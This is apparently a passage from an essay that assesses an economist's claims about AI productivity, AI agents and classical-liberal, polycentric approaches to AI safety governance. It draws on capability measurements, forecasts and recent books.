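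Gains on single tasks also shrink when spread over an economy. If the tasks that AI speeds up fill a fifth of all working hours, and each takes a quarter less time, the saving is 5 per cent of hours. Official forecasts for Australia are similar. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over a decade. In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), Bill Browne writes that the gains forecast by the Commission and the Treasury are enough to roughly maintain the status quo. He adds that AI has so far had little observable effect on employment or the wider economy. General-purpose technologies usually take years to affect such figures, so Berg may yet prove right about the scale, but the national gain can't be inferred from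 a 40 per cent gain on some tasks.

The 2023 submission argued against expecting mass unemployment because generative AI typically works through "co-production". A person finds a problem worth solving, writes the prompt, judges the output and tries again, drawing on local knowledge that the model lacks. The argument is in the style of Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who held that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

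It described the chatbots of 2023 well, but it fits the systems of late 2026 much less well. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour on METR's largely software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A system that can carry out several days' work after one instruction doesn't need a person to correct each step.

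Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consulting study, has noticed the change in his own work. Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, quotes him describing how he had a recent model make a map. The map required hundreds of small judgements, and the model "just made them" without giving him a chance to weigh in.

Part of the 2023 argument still holds. It was Mollick who decided that he wanted a map, and METR's tasks come with clear goals that many jobs lack. If a model succeeds half the time, someone also has to notice when it fails. But the submission described human direction as "indispensable", and on a growing range of work people now supply little more than the goal. So far, the submission's forecast about jobs has held up better than the reason given for it.

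### The books of 2025 and 2026

In *Institutional Acceleration* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), Berg, Allen and Potts argue that digital technologies change the rules and organisations through which people trade, as well as the goods they make, and that this kind of change is speeding up. They extend their 2020 argument that blockchains bring more institutional forms into competition, and now include AI among the causes. If they are right, the firms and markets for which a regulator wrote its rules may have changed by the time those rules take effect.

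Berg gives his views on AI most fully in *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach* (2026), a 232-page book in a Palgrave series on classical liberalism. A German bookseller dated it 7 July 2026, while a Hungarian one listed it for September.

According to the publisher's description, Berg argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that classical liberalism helped inspire the design of AI and should guide its development. The early chapters contrast design with discovery and treat neural networks as emergent orders, meaning patterns that nobody planned in detail, like a language or a market price. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, did cite Hayek's work on the mind as a forerunner of his own. But Rosenblatt borrowed from Hayek's psychology, and we can't infer how governments should regulate neural networks from an idea that helps explain how they learn.

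Chapters 4 and 5 cover prosperity and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Berg treats agents as capital goods, things people make to produce other things, like a lathe or a delivery van. This is consistent with his evidence in the X case, since a van has an owner and a driver but no intentions. The comparison fits less well for a system that chooses how to reach its goal.

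Chapter 6 covers the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not allocate resources sensibly without market prices, and Hayek added that much of the knowledge planners need is local and constantly changing. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could do what the market does. Much more capable AI makes Lange's reply worth reconsidering. Hayek's followers would answer that computing power was never the main obstacle, because people reveal what they want, and what they would give up for it, only when they trade.

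In chapter 7, Berg calls alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) an institutional problem. Engineers usually look for the solution inside the model. An institutional economist would start from the fact that people have never been perfectly aligned with one another, yet contracts, courts and competition let them cooperate. The chaotic-robots paper took the same approach by limiting what the model could do instead of changing the model.

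Berg proposes polycentric governance for AI safety, with several independent centres making rules instead of one authority. According to the publisher's summary, he favours "pluralism, contestability, and due process over precautionary control". The idea owes much to Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how overlapping local bodies ran American city services and how villagers managed shared fisheries and irrigation. If one centre makes a bad rule, the damage is limited and the others can learn from it, whereas a single regulator's bad rule applies to everyone.

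Whether this makes AI safer depends on how many of the centres must approve a model. If five bodies each had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, requiring all five approvals would reduce the chance of release to one in 100,000. If the developer could choose its reviewer and needed only one approval, the chance would be about 41 per cent, four times that with a single regulator. But if each body also had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, requiring all five approvals would block about 41 per cent of safe models. Classical liberals value the freedom to leave one set of rules for another, which tends to favour requiring only one approval.

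The title of Chapter 8, "Doomerism and the Institutions of Liberty", uses a dismissive word for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. The chapter is Berg's only readily found public statement on catastrophic risk. His 2023 submission left the subject out, and Future Campus presents the chaotic-robots proposal as one that needs no thinking about safety on a "civilisational timescale". Catastrophic risk is also the hardest test of polycentric governance, because a society can't change its rules after a disaster it does not survive. The Ostroms' villagers could overfish, see the catch fall and change their rules the next season.
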